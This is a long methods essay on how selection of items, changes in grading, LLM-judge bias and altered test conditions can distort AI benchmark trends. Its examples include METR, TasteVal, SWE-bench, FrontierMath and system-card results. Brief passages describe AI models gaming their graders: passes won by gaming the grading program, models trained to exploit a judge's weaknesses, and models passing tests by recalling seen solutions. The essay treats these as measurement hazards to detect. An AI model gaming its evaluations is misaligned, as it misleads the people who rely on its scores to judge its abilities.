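Within the two years, the curves are never much more than two points apart, which is less than the error in one score. Two years later, they differ by 33 points. An S-curve with a ceiling of 100 also fits the scores and reaches 68, so we can't tell from the scores where the ceiling is.

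The usual formulas for forecast error assume that the trend stays straight, and they leave out the uncertainty about whether it will. Under that assumption, a forecast from the line through eight models with independent errors of 3.5 points has a standard error of 5.8 points two years past the last model.

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) fits four shapes of growth in AI ability to METR's own results, using a model that estimates each AI's ability and each task's difficulty together. A straight line means the time horizon doubles at a constant rate, and a quadratic means it grows faster than exponentially. A power law can bend either way, and an S-curve has a ceiling. All four fitted about equally well, both in predicting results left out of the fit and in how closely their predicted probabilities matched the actual pass rates.

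| Shape | Average date for a one-month horizon | Average date for a 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| S-curve | Almost never reached | Almost never reached |

Moss also tried a curve on which the horizon becomes infinite at a finite date. The data hardly changed the range Moss had initially assumed for that date.

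Kwa replied that METR has results going back to GPT-2 in 2019, and guessed that only the straight line and a slightly faster power law would fit the whole period well. The objection is sensible, since a longer series should rule out more curves. Kwa and colleagues had already found that a straight line in minutes, rather than in doublings, fits the 2019 to 2025 data poorly, as does a hyperbola.

Moss then refitted all four shapes to the combined data, and their predictive scores were still close. The early models added a visible kink that no single smooth curve fit well, and Moss thought forecasts should exclude those models. In a later comment, Korenblit fitted a line that bends in early 2024 and found it only slightly better than a straight one.

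The long series shows that horizons have grown roughly exponentially, but it doesn't show whether growth will speed up or level off. Kwa and colleagues note that the early part of an S-curve looks very much like an exponential. The three rising curves differ by less than a year on when models will reach a one-month horizon, but the choice of curve matters far more for distant thresholds. Kwa's note for METR gives the example of a forecast by the AI Futures Project, in which changing one assumption about how fast growth will accelerate can move the arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

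### A three-month doubling from eight tasks

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) reports one of the fastest recent trends. It tests how well models design machine-learning experiments and interpret the results, a skill the paper calls experimental research taste. Its eight unpublished tasks cover subjects such as choosing training data and fine-tuning models. The model under test describes an experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, runs it and reports back. The model then plans the next experiment. Each run is limited to 40 hours of computing on a single H100 graphics processor and 120 hours overall.

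The researchers recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, who directed the same coding agent under the same limits. The best human attempt on each task became the baseline. A model's compute multiplier is the computing time the baseline needed to reach a given score, divided by the time the model needed. If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score and the model took 20, the multiplier is 2. For models far from human level, Jaffe and Sherburn compared them with GPT-4 or Claude Opus 5.0 instead and converted the result.

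The study tested 20 models from 2023 to 2026, with six runs per task, and fitted the trend to the 17 it classed as frontier models. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.30 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025 (interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14.0 months before that (interval 6.6 to 54).

Jaffe and Sherburn avoided several of the problems above. They resampled the tasks jointly for all models. They didn't require each model to set a record on their own test, so the fit includes GPT-5.4, which scored below the earlier GPT-5.2. Leaving out the two newest models barely changed the result. The median doubling time across the resampled fits was then 3.0 months, compared with 2.7 months with all the models.

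The main weakness is that there are only eight tasks. A model's multipliers on different tasks often differ by orders of magnitude, so the choice of tasks accounts for most of the uncertainty. Resampling so few tasks probably gives too narrow an interval, as it did with Qiu's ten problem templates. The 24 experts mainly fix the level that counts as 1, so adding more would make the comparison with humans more reliable but would do little to improve the estimate of the slope.

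The interval also treats the 17 models as fixed, so it leaves out the error from their scatter around the two fitted lines. Judging by the published multipliers and the closeness of the fit, that scatter is about 0.4 of a doubling. If the 11 models from GPT-5.2 onwards were spread evenly over ten months, the scatter alone would allow a doubling time between roughly 2.4 and 4 months. Leaving it out therefore matters less than having so few tasks, at least if the models are independent.

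But all 17 models come from two companies. Five of the six models before GPT-5.2 are OpenAI's, while six of the 11 from GPT-5.2 onward are Anthropic's. An Anthropic model does the coding in every run, so if Anthropic's models work better with it, the shift toward Anthropic would steepen the later trend. That shift can't explain the whole rise, since OpenAI's models went from 0.28 with GPT-5.2 to 1.60 with GPT-6 Astra.

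The choice of measure makes an even larger difference. Jaffe and Sherburn also scored each model's final result on a scale where a weak starting solution is 0 and the best expert is 1. On this scale, performance doubled every 14.6 months, with an interval of 8.4 to 29.8, and they found no significant change of pace. Between Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose from 0.84 to 2.30, while the final score rose only from 1.01 to 1.14. Scores improve slowly late in a run, so a slightly better model can reach the expert's final score many hours sooner. Which measure suits a forecast depends on whether saved computing time or better results matter more.

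The rapid improvement on these tasks is real, but its rate is too uncertain to extrapolate far. A doubling time of 3.0 months means a 16-fold increase in a year, while the ends of the published interval give increases of about fivefold and more than 130-fold. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their central rate into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that the same rate holds for research at the leading laboratories, which use far more than one processor.

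## What does choosing items after seeing results do to a trend?

The error formulas for scores and slopes assume that the experts fixed the items before any model attempted them. But laboratories and evaluators keep changing their sets, usually after seeing results. They may keep only the items that the current best model fails, delete items that look broken, add harder items once models solve the old ones, or run many evaluations and publish a few. Each of these can create or distort a trend even if the models don't change.

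### Keeping only the items that a model fails

A set that the best model already passes is of little use for testing the next one, so people who want a hard set often try each candidate item on a current model and discard the ones it solves. Suppose a laboratory has 400 candidates. Its model can't solve 200 of them and solves each of the other 200 half the time. The laboratory runs the model once on each item and keeps the items it fails. The new set has about 300 items, made up of the 200 the model can't solve and about 100 that it happened to fail. The model's recorded score on this set is zero.

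If the laboratory runs the same model again, the model will pass about half of those 100 items and score 50/300, or about 17%. The next model will also score about 17% if it is exactly as good, which will look like a 17-point gain on a chart. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Results selected for being extreme tend to be less extreme when measured again, because luck contributed to the first measurement. If Model A's score in the eight-model example were 17 points too low for this reason, the slope would rise by about 4 points a year.

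Running the model more times before filtering would help. If the laboratory kept only items that the model failed five times out of five, about six of the items it passes half the time would survive, and the model would score about 1.5% on a fresh run. The laboratory could also discard the filtering run and score the model again on the finished set.

Neither step removes a second bias, which comes from the filtering model's particular weaknesses. Suppose two models each pass half of the candidate items, each gives the same answers every time it is run, and their item results have a correlation of 0.5. If the laboratory keeps only the items that one model fails, that model will score zero on them on every run, while the other, equally good model will pass 25% of them.

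*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, 2025) is a set of expert questions screened this way against leading models of the time. Those models still scored above zero in the full evaluation. On the text-only questions, GPT-4o got 2.3%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.3% and o1 7.8%. A later model's score is evidence of progress only if it is higher than scores like these.

Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, studied sets filtered by a panel of models, where an item is kept if few enough of them pass it. One model's result matters only when the rest of the panel leaves the item right at the threshold. The item is then kept if that model fails it and removed if it passes, so filtering on the model's own result can remove some of its passes from the set but none of its failures. Li proves that a model never gains from its own result being used in the filter, compared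 with an outside model taking its place on the panel, as long as the same answers are used for filtering and scoring.

On BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, Li found that the penalty still applied to panel members when the prompt was formatted differently. Filling half the panel with models from one line also put that line's other models at a modest disadvantage. A laboratory that filters items with its own model has a panel of one, so part of the penalty may apply to its later models, and a competitor's model may look better than it is.

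Phang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered language tests against one model at a time. The ranking of the other models depended on which model did the filtering, and no model rose in the ranking when the filtering model shared its pretrained base. On two of the tests, every model scored between about 35% and 45%, so a few items could change the ranking a lot.

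Filtering also changes what a set covers. Bowman and Dahl (2021) point out in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that filtering can remove whole skills from the set if the filtering model has already mastered them. If a later model loses one of those skills, its score won't show the loss.

The filter keeps faulty items more often than sound ones, because a model that answers correctly will fail an item with a wrong answer key. Suppose 20 of the 400 candidates have wrong answer keys, and the model passes 80% of the sound ones. The filter keeps all 20 faulty items and 76 sound ones, which raises the share of faulty items from 5% to 21%. *Humanity's Last Exam* may have this problem. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from the exam, 16 of which had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible.

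### Deleting items that look broken

The obvious place to look for faulty items is among the best model's failures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes such an audit. Software engineers had already selected the benchmark's 500 tasks from 1,699 candidates, with three reviewers for each. OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs and had at least six engineers review each one. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. The most common fault was that the tests required a detail missing from the task description, such as a function name, and so rejected correct work.

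That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the set. If models could pass them only by luck or by having seen the solutions, a model with neither advantage would score at most about 84%. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and a reader could have mistaken the effect of faulty tests for slowing progress.

Deleting the 82 tasks would raise a model's score from 80% to 96% if it had failed all of them, but only to 88% if it had passed 31. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that looked almost impossible. In one case, the model's written reasoning showed that it had recalled the required parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark instead of deleting tasks.

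An audit of failures is good at finding tests that are too strict, but it will miss most tests that are too lenient. In the eight-model example, suppose 20 of the 200 items are debatable, and Model H passed 14 and failed six. A reviewer who checks only the failures will delete those six, which raises H's score from 72% to 74%. If the reviewer didn't know the results, they would delete all 20, and the score would stay at 72%. Two points is less than the chance error in one score, but this bias always favours the model under review, and a larger set would have it too.

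OpenAI's next audit, of SWE-Bench Pro, looked for both kinds of fault. OpenAI had recommended this benchmark after dropping SWE-bench Verified, and the best models' scores on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests were too strict and others accepted incomplete work, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model scoring 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, which contributed at least 10 points to its score.

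Epoch AI repaired FrontierMath, its set of very hard and mostly unpublished mathematics problems, after finding faults in it. Tiers 1–3 are the main set, and Tier 4 holds the hardest problems. Epoch AI had estimated from second reviews of a random subsample that about one problem in 20 needed correction. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. After human checks, Epoch released a second version in June that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, leaving 338.

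The corrections moved scores by far more than sampling error could. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives GPT-5.4 Pro's results on the old version, and Mikhail Doroshenko's benchmark newsletter gives its results on the new version. The scores for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's June release, are from Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

| Model and version | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
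|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, old version | 50% | 38% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, corrected version | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5, corrected version | 87% | 88% |

The gain on Tiers 1–3 is 37 points if GPT-5.4 Pro's old score is compared with Fable 5's new one, but only about five points if both models are scored on the corrected problems. On Tier 4, the gain is 50 points in the mixed comparison and 29 on the corrected problems, so Fable 5's lead there is large either way.

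Epoch AI reports that scores rose for all models and that their ranking stayed similar. If the faults lowered every model's score by the same proportion as GPT-5.4 Pro's, correcting them would make the slope on Tiers 1–3 about 1.6 times as steep. The old version would then have understated progress in points per year while still ranking the models well.

The faults also affected forecasts. Epoch AI had earlier concluded that less than 70% of FrontierMath was within reach of models at the time, assuming that 7% of the problems were erroneous. Faults probably put some of the remaining problems out of reach, however good the models were at mathematics.

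### Adding harder items as models solve the old ones

Adding hard items changes the shape of a trend even if the laboratory rescores every model. Suppose the laboratory in the eight-model example adds 100 hard items. Models A to F pass none of them, G passes 10 and H passes 20. On all 300 items, the slope falls from 23.2 to 17.7 points a year. B's lead over A shrinks from 7 points to 4.7, while H's lead over G grows from 7 points to 8.0, so progress now appears to speed up.

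If the laboratory chooses new items because only its newest models can do some of them, the curve will tend to bend upwards. The enlarged set isn't necessarily misleading, though, because the old one couldn't show that G and H could do some much harder tasks.

METR's move from Time Horizon 1 to Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026 is a well-documented real case. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which raised the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks estimated to take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The new tasks came from a collection METR already had and had passed its quality checks after the original study. METR removed or changed tasks mostly because they were confusing, easy to game or wrongly scored.

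The table shows how long the time horizon took to double under each version. The last row comes from a straight-line fit to the log horizons of the seven models with both an old and a new estimate in METR's comparison.

| Models included | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |
| Same seven models, 2023 to 2025 | 174 days | 138 days |

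The doubling time since 2019 hardly changed, partly because METR reused the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. For models since 2023, it fell by 21%. This fall comes from how METR tested the models, not from the slightly different selection of models, because the same seven models also show a fall of 21%.

Leaving out the 2023 models also shortens the doubling time, from 165 days to 109 on the old tasks alone. The fall from the old 165 days to the new 89 therefore combines two changes. In proportional terms, the later starting date accounts for about two thirds of the fall and the new tasks for about a third.

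The measured rate of progress rose mainly because two 2023 versions of GPT-4 did worse on the new test. Their lower horizons account for about three quarters of the change in slope for the seven models, and higher estimates for the five 2025 models account for the rest.

METR changed its testing software at the same time. On the old tasks, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes with the old software to 6.0 with the new, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. METR concluded that the software explained a relatively small share of the changes, and on the new tasks the old and new software gave very similar results for the three models it compared. The January figures also contain a fitting mistake that METR corrected in March 2026. Both versions have the mistake, so it probably affects the comparison less than it affects any single horizon.

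The new doubling time of 131 days is within the old 95% interval of 129 to 211 days, but this is weak reassurance because, as METR points out, the interval describes how far the estimate might move with an entirely new set of tasks, and the new version kept 155 of the 170 old ones. METR attributes the slight shift in difficulty to updating the collection "without having a rigid selection criteria", but considers the new version better overall. The enlarged collection was soon too easy as well. METR (2026) described it as nearly saturated in a February progress report and added tasks again in November.

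### Publishing the best of many evaluations

A laboratory can also report a false gain by choosing which results to publish, even if its test items are sound and unchanged. Suppose it runs 20 evaluations on two equally good models, and the measured change on each has a standard error of 3.5 points. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the largest of the 20 changes will be, on average, 1.87 standard errors above zero, or about 6.5 points. A laboratory that publishes only the evaluation with the largest gain will typically report a gain of about that size.

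| Evaluations run | Average of the largest apparent gain | Chance that at least one gain exceeds 1.96 standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 2.5% |
| 5 | 4.1 points | 12% |
| 20 | 6.5 points | 40% |
| 50 | 7.9 points | 72% |

If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, as they might if the evaluations are similar, the average gain for the best of 20 evaluations falls to 4.6 points. With independent errors, publishing the best three instead of the best one gives an average gain of 5.1 points. The ordinary 95% interval around any of these gains would be wrong, because it assumes the result would have been published whatever it was.

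The effect on a trend depends on when the laboratory chooses what to report. If it picks one evaluation after seeing the first results and reports it for every later release, the first gain is inflated but the later ones are unbiased. If it chooses again for each release, every reported gain is too large, and a forecaster who adds them up will overestimate progress by more with each release.

Selective reporting happens with public benchmarks. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested a range of prompts on embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. For most models, the developer's published score was above the model's median score across these prompts. The study notes that this can happen without any intent to mislead, if developers report the prompt that worked best during development. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found a similar problem on Chatbot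 Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes. Some developers tested several versions privately and submitted the best, which tended to favour large companies.

Other evidence suggests that the total effect on well-known benchmarks is modest. Ho and colleagues estimated models' capabilities twice, once using benchmarks on which a leading laboratory had published at least one result and once using benchmarks on which none had. The two estimates differed by about a sixth of a year's progress, which was not statistically significant. This is more reassuring about public benchmarks than about internal sets, because outsiders can run the public tests that a company leaves out, but only the company knows how many internal evaluations it ran.

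The same problem affects claims about AI in research mathematics. In 2026, AI systems solved several well-known open problems, but the successes don't show how many problems the systems tried. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao: "Successes are announced and failures are not." They fixed a list of 68 open problems posed by Paul Erdős, gave five AI models up to $300 per problem, and reported every result. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the others solved none.

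But their list has its own selection effect. Every problem had to be open in August 2026, which excluded any that earlier models had already solved. The zeros for older models partly reflect this rule, so a trend drawn from them to a later model would start too low.

### Revising a set without bending its trend

Leaving faulty items in a set also does harm, because they reject good work and can make steady progress look like a plateau. OpenAI also found evidence that models that had seen SWE-bench Verified's problems in training were more likely to pass its underspecified tests, so the faults made a test of programming partly a test of memory. If a laboratory never revised its items, its trend would be consistent but would not measure what the laboratory intended.

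A laboratory can remove much of the danger by fixing its rules in advance. Before testing a model, it can write down what counts as a fault, who decides and which evaluations it will report. It can also set rules for new items, such as the mix of subjects and lengths, before anyone knows which tasks the latest model can do.

Educational testing has long had such rules. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe how test developers usually try items on a representative sample of people before using them, then check each item's statistics. An item that strong candidates fail more often than weak ones is suspect. For AI, this check uses results from many models, so it is less likely to favour the newest one. It also requires item-by-item results, which Jiang and colleagues want developers to release.

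Blind deletion means the people who judge an item don't know which models passed it. Blind judging isn't enough on its own, because model results are a good way to find faults. The early human reviews of FrontierMath missed most of its errors. If several strong models agree on an answer that differs from the key, somebody should check the key. A reasonable compromise is to use results to choose which items to check, examine passes as well as failures, and leave the verdict to reviewers who haven't seen the results. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, five engineers judged each flagged task from its description, tests and reference solution before they looked at the automated analysis, although they knew the task had been flagged.

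After any change to the set, the laboratory should rescore every model on the chart. Rescoring needs only the old answers if an item was deleted or its answer key corrected, but a rewritten question needs a new run. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records both kinds of correction from January 2026. Epoch could mark the stored answers again for one problem, but for the other it reran only models that had scored above 10% on Tier 4. GPT-5.2 Pro got both problems right, which is worth about four percentage points on a set of 48. The models that Epoch didn't rerun could not gain from the second correction, though they probably wouldn't have solved the problem.

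If older models have been retired and can't be run on a new test, the evaluator can compare them with newer models on the items that stayed the same. By METR's counts, the January revision left 102 tasks unchanged. A trend fitted to those tasks alone would show how much of the faster doubling depends on the new and altered tasks.

A held-out portion is a part of the set that plays no role in any choice. A laboratory with 20 evaluations could split each in half, use the first halves to pick the evaluation with the largest gain, and report that evaluation's gain on its second half. If the models are equally good, the reported gain will average zero. Using half the items makes each measured change less precise, raising its standard error from 3.5 points to about 4.9.

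Comparing scores on a small held-out set can fail to reveal even a large problem. OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, had the solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, and Epoch AI held back the other 53. On the uncorrected version of the benchmark, Epoch found that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest, a difference that was not statistically significant. With only 53 problems in the smaller group, the standard error of the difference is about 7.5 points, so the true gap would have to be about 21 points for this comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

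## What happens to a trend when the grading changes?

A laboratory can change the trend by marking answers differently, even if every item in its set stays the same. It may replace its LLM judge with a newer version or reword the rubric, the judge's marking instructions. Human raters may grow stricter as they see better work. Someone may correct the answer key, as Epoch AI did for FrontierMath. Evaluators may also change how they treat cheating. If 10 of Model H's 144 passes in the eight-model example came from gaming the grading program, H scores 72% when those passes count and 67% when they are marked as failures. Newer models may also get better tools or a larger token budget, the limit on how much text a model can write while it works.

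A model's score also depends on the rule for combining marks. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 on the Legal Agent Benchmark, where each task has between 23 and 194 marking criteria. The model met 92% of the criteria on average but met all of them on only 17% of the tasks, and either number could go on a chart as its score.

### How a grader's errors move a score

A grader's sensitivity is the share of correct answers that it passes, and its specificity is the share of wrong answers that it fails. If a model's true pass rate is p, the grader passes some of its correct answers and, by mistake, some of its wrong ones. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard formula for the result:

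observed rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity).

Take a model that is right on exactly half of the items, and two graders whose error rates are mirror images.

| Grader | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.90 | 0.95 | 45.0% | 2.5% | 47.5% |
| Lenient | 0.95 | 0.90 | 47.5% | 5.0% | 52.5% |

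Switching from the strict grader to the lenient one raises the score by five points, although the model hasn't changed. Checking the graders' accuracy would not reveal this, because both grade 92.5% of this model's answers correctly.

The formula can also be written as

observed rate = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × p.

The multiplier of p is 0.85 for both graders. A laboratory that used either one throughout would measure a true slope of 23.2 points a year as 19.7, so the trend would be too flat but have no false bend. If it switched from strict to lenient after Model D, the last four scores would each be five points higher, which would add 2.9 points a year to the slope, almost twice the slope's standard error from sampling items. In the example, an LLM judge marks only 50 of the 200 items, so the effect would be a quarter as large.

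A laboratory that knows its grader's error rates can use them to estimate the true pass rate from the observed one. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this adjustment, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. In one of the paper's examples, a judge passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of correct ones, so a true gain of ten points appears as six. Correcting this means dividing both the observed gain and its standard error by 0.6. A standard error of 3.5 points becomes 5.8, before allowing for any uncertainty about the error rates themselves. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that using one set of error rates for every model biases the comparison if the judge makes different errors on different models' answers.

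### The same judge with newer models

A judge's error rates can change even if the judge stays the same, because they depend on the answers it marks. Suppose a strict judge passes 90% of right answers from any model and fails 95% of an early model's wrong answers. A later model writes longer and more confident wrong answers, and the judge fails only 85% of those. If each model is right half the time, the early one scores 47.5% and the later one 52.5%, so the chart shows a five-point gain even though accuracy hasn't changed.

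Arawjo (2026) notes in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that LLM judges are known to favour long answers, confident answers and their own answers. Training could make this worse. If a laboratory rewards a model for scoring well with a judge similar to the one in its evaluation, the model may learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses as well as learning the skill being tested. A little feedback from a judge may not be enough to cause this. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested research proposals that had been revised against a judge for six rounds and found no moderate or large gain specific to that judge, but training gives a model far more feedback than six rounds of revision.

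### What happens when a new judge takes over

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured how much judges change between versions. Twelve language models scored 977 Brazilian practice essays three times each, using the same rubric and a scale from 0 to 1,000. The panel included five pairs of older and newer models from the same company.

| Older judge | Newer judge | Change in average score |
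|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain. If a school had switched its grader from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between two equally good groups of pupils, scores would have falsely appeared to fall by 133 points, about three quarters of a standard deviation in the human scores. Trained people are much more consistent with one another than language models are. On a separate collection of English essays, the average marks of two human raters differed by about 1% of the scale, while those of the harshest and most lenient language models differed by 15% to 33%.

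Correlation with human scores, a common check on a judge, does not detect such shifts. On the Brazilian essays, it was between 0.47 and 0.56 for all twelve judges, although their average scores differed by up to 219 points. A judge can take 100 points off every essay without changing its correlation with human scores.

A newer judge may be harsher or more lenient than the one it replaces, though people who plan for a change of judge often assume it will be harsher. Zhang and Yang found no consistent direction when they tested this with machine-learning research proposals. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, but Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Mistral-Small 3.2 wrote specific comments on each proposal but gave 93% of them the same score, so no adjustment to its scores can recover the differences among those proposals.

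The change from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 is a bigger problem for trends. Gemma 4 marked the weakest third of the proposals 0.80 standard deviations lower than Gemma 3 did, and the strongest third 0.43 higher. If early AI models' answers resemble the weak proposals and later models' answers resemble the strong ones, marking the whole series with Gemma 4 would give a steeper slope than using Gemma 3 throughout. Each trend would be internally consistent, and only human marks could show which was more accurate.

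Judges have a lot of discretion when they grade essays and proposals. A judge that only compares a final answer with a key has less, so grading shifts are probably smaller on many internal evaluation sets. The risk of a shift is greatest for tasks that call for a written report or analysis.

### Why high agreement isn't enough

Researchers often compare a judge with human raters on a small sample, find good agreement, and then analyse the judge's scores as if people had given them. Arawjo shows that this can produce false positives, meaning statistically significant differences where no real difference exists.

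In one demonstration, Arawjo used 860 essays on four topics by students learning English. Trained raters' scores showed no significant difference between the topics (p = 0.47, so chance alone would produce differences at least this large about half the time). Arawjo then averaged the scores of six language models. On a sample of 30 essays per topic, their agreement with the human raters, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.66, which researchers conventionally call "substantial". Yet an ordinary test on the models' scores found a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002). The models had overrated one topic by 0.15 points on a five-point scale and underrated another by 0.06.

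The test failed because it assumes errors average out over many essays, but these errors were tied to the topic. More essays would only have made the false difference look more certain. The same can happen when comparing successive AI models instead of essay topics.

In Arawjo's simulations, better agreement often came with a higher risk of false positives. For ratings on a five-point scale, false positives were most common when agreement was between about 0.80 and 0.90, and their rate returned to the intended 5% only when agreement was above 0.99. For pass/fail marks, better agreement lowered the risk, but the false-positive rate was still about 37% at a kappa of 0.81.

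In a simple example, two equally good models each answer 200 items, human scores have a standard deviation of one point, and a judge overrates one model by 0.2 points. If the judge makes no other errors, its scores correlate almost perfectly with the human scores, yet an ordinary significance test gives a false positive 52% of the time. Adding random noise to the judge's scores, also with a standard deviation of one point, lowers the correlation to about 0.7, but it partly hides the bias and reduces the false positive rate to 29%. A fairly precise judge with a small bias can therefore be more misleading than a noisy one. The risk disappears only when the judge's agreement with human scores is close enough to perfect to rule out bias.

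### Correcting a judge with a few human marks

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) removes a judge's bias without anyone having to identify its cause. People mark a random sample of the answers that the judge has already marked, and the average gap between the two sets of marks estimates the bias:

corrected score = judge's average on all answers + average of (human mark − judge's mark) on the sample.

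Suppose a judge passes 60% of a model's 1,000 answers. In a random sample of 50 of them, the judge passes 31 and human graders pass 27. The human pass rate is 8 points lower, so the corrected score is 52%. The 95% interval has to include the uncertainty in that gap, which is estimated from only 50 answers. PPI++, a refinement of this method, also gives the judge's marks a weight between zero and one, so that a poor judge has little influence on the result.

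In the essay example, Arawjo used the 30 human marks per topic to correct the scores, and the false difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31). Over 300 repetitions with different random samples, the corrected test found a significant difference 5% of the time, the expected rate when there is no real difference.

The correction can also reveal a real gain that the judge missed. In a simulated case, a new version of a feedback tool wrote shorter, better responses, worth 1.5 points more on a 25-point scale. Because the judge favoured longer responses, it scored the two versions almost equally. With 15 human marks per version, the corrected gain was 1.43 points, with an interval of 0.53 to 2.32. The same bias could hide progress if newer models wrote more concisely.

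PPI helps most when there are far more answers than people can mark. If people mark n of the N answers, and their marks have a correlation of ρ with the judge's, the corrected score is about as precise as one from

n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

human marks. Take a set of 200 items with 30 human marks and a ρ² of 0.4, the lowest value at which Arawjo considers a judge worth using. The formula gives 45. A score of 60% then has a standard error of 7.3 points, twice the 3.5 points that a naive calculation gives for 200 items. With an excellent judge, for which ρ² is 0.8, the standard error is still 5.1 points. For a set this small, it may be better to have people mark every answer.

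A trend also needs a human-marked sample for every model, since the judge may treat the models differently. Arawjo recommends at least 30 marks for each, or 240 for the eight models in the example. Arawjo's free package, evalstats, applies the correction automatically if there are at least 15 human marks and 50 judge marks, though it can't yet combine it with repeated runs of the same items. The method assumes that the sample was chosen at random and that the same answers weren't used to tune the judge. It also treats the human marks as the truth, so they need to be accurate.

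### Tools, token budgets and a corrected system card

Changing the tools a model can use during a test can affect the score more than changing the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports results with and without software tools. In BenchCAD, models see pictures of a three-dimensional part and write code to reproduce it, and they are scored from 0 to 1 on how well their shape overlaps the original. In ScreenSpot-Pro, models locate a button or other element in a screenshot.

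| Test | Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| BenchCAD, 1,000 items | Claude Mythos Preview | 0.356 | 0.610 |
| BenchCAD, 1,000 items | Claude Mythos 5 | 0.379 | 0.650 |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | Claude Mythos Preview | 79.3% | 93.0% |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | 87.3% | 90.7% |

On BenchCAD, tools raised Mythos 5's score by 0.271, about twelve times its lead over the earlier Mythos Preview when neither model used tools. On ScreenSpot-Pro, Mythos 5 was eight points ahead of the earlier model when neither used tools and two points behind when both did. A chart comparing the earlier model without tools to the later one with tools would show an 11-point gain.

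Keeping the conditions fixed isn't always fair either. A token limit that was generous for an early model may cut off a later one that reasons at greater length. On OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use, Anthropic raised the limit from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens per turn and fixed a bug in a zoom tool. When it retested Mythos Preview, it found it had been underreporting that model's performance. Without the retest, readers would have credited the next model with some of the improvement.

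BenchCAD also shows that it can be hard to know which grading rule applied to a score. The benchmark's grading program requires each part in a particular software format, and Anthropic noticed that it rejected equivalent geometry that models such as GPT-5.5 had produced in another format. The system card that Anthropic released on June 9, 2026 described a grading change to accept both formats. On June 25, the company issued a correction because the runs behind the published scores had not included this change.

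The scores stayed the same, at 0.384 for Mythos 5 on the full benchmark. Anthropic expects the grading change to have a negligible effect and plans to use the new grading method in future system cards. The mistake was probably harmless, but a forecaster relying on the original card would have believed that the old and new scores followed the same rule, and outsiders could not have discovered the mistake from the scores alone.

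### The 1986 reading anomaly

Changed test conditions caused a false alarm about American pupils' reading. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tracks achievement over decades by testing samples of pupils across the country. Its 1986 reading results showed a steep fall since 1984 among 9- and 17-year-olds, but a slight improvement among 13-year-olds. In *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988) ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. They suspected changes in the assessment process but could not estimate their effect from the existing data.

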